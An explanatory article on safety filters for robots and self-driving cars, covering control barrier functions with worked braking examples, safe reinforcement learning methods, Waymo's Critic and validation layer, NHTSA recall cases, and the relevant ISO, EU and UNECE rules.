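The simplest filter limits speed. A filter can also adjust the limit to the distance from the nearest person, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25, so the filter must trigger a stop while they are at least 0.89 metres apart. If the arm moves at a quarter of the speed and brakes in a quarter of the time, the distance falls to about 0.31 metres. A real system would add a margin for errors in the measured distance.

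Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure anyone. It suits a light, slow arm with a soft gripper. It doesn't make a kitchen knife safe, because a blade can cut with very little force.

### Braking with a control barrier function

A fixed limit can make a machine brake suddenly when it reaches the boundary. A control barrier function makes it slow down gradually instead. The function h(x) is positive when the machine's state x is safely inside the limit and zero at the boundary. At every moment, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

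dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. (The general definition allows other functions of h on the right.) With α = 1 per second, h may fall at 20 metres per second when it is 20 metres, but at only 4 metres per second when it is 4 metres. It can approach zero but never cross it.

Consider a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a suitable function is

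h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² |
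| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If the policy proposes speeding up at 1 m/s² when the car is 14 metres away, the filter makes the car brake at 3 m/s² instead. If the policy proposes braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. In general, it solves

u_safe = argmin ‖u − u_proposed‖²

over the commands u that meet the condition, which gives the smallest change that keeps the machine safe.

The more obvious choice, h = d, would not work because a car 1 metre from the obstacle at 10 m/s would still have a positive h, although no amount of braking could prevent the crash. The safe set has to exclude states where a crash is unavoidable, as well as the crash itself. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finding a valid barrier function for a machine with limited controls is much harder than using one. A humanoid with dozens of joints has no formula as simple as the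 one line of algebra that works for a car on a straight road.

### Keeping a stop available

A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by always having a safe stop ready:

1. The software simulates the proposed command for one control step, followed by a full stop.
2. If the simulated motion stays within every limit, the machine executes the command and stores the stop.
3. If it doesn't, the machine executes the stop that it stored one step earlier.

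The machine only needs to start in a state from which it can stop safely, because each step then leaves it with another checked way to stop. This also assumes that a stopped machine is safe. That is usually true of an arm bolted to a table, but other traffic may hit a car stopped in a freeway lane, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall over.

### What a filter assumes and what it misses

The braking example assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road limits it to 3 m/s², its stopping distance from 10 m/s is 16.7 metres, not 10. At 14 metres from the obstacle, the filter would calculate a margin of 4 metres when the car could no longer stop in time. Sensor delay has a similar effect, because a measurement 0.2 seconds old makes the obstacle seem 2 metres further away. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the filter does nothing.

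Engineers can assume weaker brakes and slower sensors, but the filter then intervenes more often. The filter can also stop the machine from finishing its task. In simulations in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a barrier filter created resting points at the edge of an obstacle, where the machine could get stuck on its way to the goal. Retraining the controller together with the filter removed the stable resting point.

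Some dangers are hard to describe with distances and speeds, such as spilling the contents of an open bag while a robot arm lifts it. For this task, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a filter that learns from camera images. An earlier kind of learned filter switched completely between the task policy and a safety policy, which prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The newer method makes smaller corrections. Like a reward model, a learned filter can still make mistakes on unfamiliar images.

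A filter for speed, force and distance also can't prevent a robot from acting on the wrong object. For example, an arm that gently opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one stays within every limit.

### How a filter changes what a policy learns

A filter can also make training harder. When the car in the braking example is 14 metres from the obstacle, the filter replaces proposed accelerations of 0, +2 and +5 m/s² with the same braking of 3 m/s². All three proposals lead to the same motion and reward, so the policy can't learn that 0 was the least dangerous. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

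A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the filter's correction. At 0.1 per m/s², proposing 0 incurs a penalty of 0.3 and proposing +5 incurs 0.8, so the policy learns to propose safer commands. The penalty doesn't let the policy trade risk for progress again, because the filter still blocks the unsafe command.

Engineers can treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings or build it into the policy and send training signals through it. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing is more harmful when the filter is built into the policy, because the filter then removes part of the training signal. But with suitable extra penalties, this approach worked as well as or better than the other in a range of simulated tasks.

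Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set, doesn't lower the best performance a policy can eventually reach. In simulated tests, policies trained with a filter had no violations and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. The proof is compatible with action aliasing, which can slow learning without changing the best possible result. Real filters usually block some safe actions, so they can still reduce performance.

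The proof applies only if the machine keeps the same filter after training. A policy that trained behind a filter may keep proposing unsafe commands, since they never led to a crash. If engineers then remove the filter to make the robot faster, the robot will carry those commands out.

### Exploring safely on real hardware

Trial and error on a physical robot needs limits from the first attempt, before the policy has learned anything. Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy that is already safe but performs poorly. Their method, SOOPER, decides at every step whether the new policy can act:

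1. Several neural networks predict what the proposed action will do. Where they disagree, the software adds to the predicted cost.
2. It adds up the cost so far, and the predicted cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy.
3. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already used 4. An action with a predicted further cost of 5 is acceptable, but one with a predicted further cost of 7 triggers the cautious policy. The method also discounts later costs. As the networks learn from new data, their uncertainty shrinks and the new policy can act more often.

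They tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Across five training runs, the final policy received roughly twice the reward of the cautious one, and the cost stayed within its limit throughout training. The car had help a delivery robot wouldn't have, including a motion-capture system to measure its position and a person or program to reset it. The guarantee covers only the expected total cost, so it doesn't rule out hitting a tyre.

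*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules written by engineers to keep a real robot safe during training. When the robot stops making progress, it replays part of a successful demonstration.

A recovery controller can also take over when a robot starts to fall. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced falls during training this way, but only in simulations, including one of a four-legged robot. The recovery controller can fail, and the paper states that the method doesn't replace emergency stops or human supervision.

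Another option is to finish the risky learning in simulation. Mestres, Gabbita and Siu (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained policies with chance constraints, then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The drone flew between waypoints without collisions. Under their theory, a policy can still exceed its permitted risk during training, but only by a limited amount. More simulated attempts lower that limit, but not below the level of any systematic error in the estimates.

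### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo combines learned scoring with a separate check in the car. According to its blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo builds three systems from one model, the Waymo Foundation Model: a Driver that generates trajectories, a Simulator that creates traffic scenes, and a Critic that evaluates the driving. Waymo trains a large version of each, then trains smaller versions to reproduce its behaviour. The smaller Driver runs in the car.

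The Critic has much the same role as a reward model. Together with the Simulator, it supports reinforcement learning for the Driver. It also helps Waymo learn from real journeys:

1. The Critic finds poor driving in recordings from the fleet.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them.
3. The new Driver repeats the situations in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the driving has improved.
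4. Waymo releases the new version only after a safety review.

A validation layer in Waymo's cars checks every trajectory. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes it as an independent, AI-based system that applies traffic laws and hard limits based on physics. It therefore works like a safety filter, but it doesn't consist only of written rules.

The two posts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge these checks. They don't give the Critic's error rate or explain how Waymo trains it to recognise good driving. They also don't report how often the validation layer rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection.

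### Is the Critic independent?

Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But a Critic that starts from the same foundation model as the Driver may share its mistakes. Suppose the Driver fails to recognise one closed lane in 1,000. If the Critic independently misses 1% of closed lanes, both will miss one closed lane in 100,000. If the Critic misses half of the lanes that the Driver missed, both will miss one in 2,000.

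The Critic has more time than the Driver and can examine a recording after the event, when it is clear what the other cars did. So it is probably a useful check, but it is only partly independent of the Driver because they share a foundation model. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities to find problems.

The validation layer may have a similar weakness. According to Waymo, the foundation model produces a list of objects and road features that makes it possible to validate trajectories in the car, and it also produces signals for that validation. If traffic cones are missing from the list, a trajectory through them could pass every physics check. Waymo could reduce this risk by having the layer process the lidar and radar data separately, but the posts don't show whether the layer does this.

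### Recalls that involved the choice of motion

Waymo's recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, include several cases where the car chose the wrong motion. Waymo wrote the descriptions itself, and they don't show whether a learned score was responsible.

In May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could happen if the perception system gave a pole a "low damage score", the map had no hard road edge in front of the pole, the pole was in the car's intended path, and there were no other nearby objects for the car to avoid. To fix this, Waymo updated the software and added hard edges to the map as a fixed limit.

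NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it put that concern ahead of staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its November 2025 update stopped the software from prioritizing the concern this way.

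According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report gives two possible causes: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. A hard rule against entering closed lanes could fix the priority problem but not the failure to recognise the zone.

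Waymo updated every affected car by the end of June. The company then recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

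In each of these incidents, the onboard checks didn't stop the car from carrying out the wrong motion. The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and the company reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

### What standards and law require

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. The new edition has a class for very weak robots, which can use less reliable safety controls, while most robots remain in the stricter class. According to the machine safety company IBF Solutions, it also includes the rules for working alongside people that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. These rules cover guiding a robot by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and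 power and force limiting, and their limits apply however highly a reward model scores a motion.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal workplace safety institute. A European Parliament summary lists six kinds of machinery that need an outside assessment, two of which involve safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned safety filter could therefore need an outside assessment, but a reward model may not if it only ranks motions and a conventional filter handles safety.

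The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also those that stop learning beforehand. Most deployed models are the second kind, so the definition matters a great deal to manufacturers.

For vehicles, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera network failing to recognise a closed lane. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for developers of autonomous products to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

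On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, explained that the drafts rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs records. A manufacturer could use a scorer's accuracy as evidence but would still have to show that the whole vehicle is safe enough when the scorer is wrong.

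The forum also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which would take effect in the US only if the government adopted it. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. States can act separately, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from its freeways.
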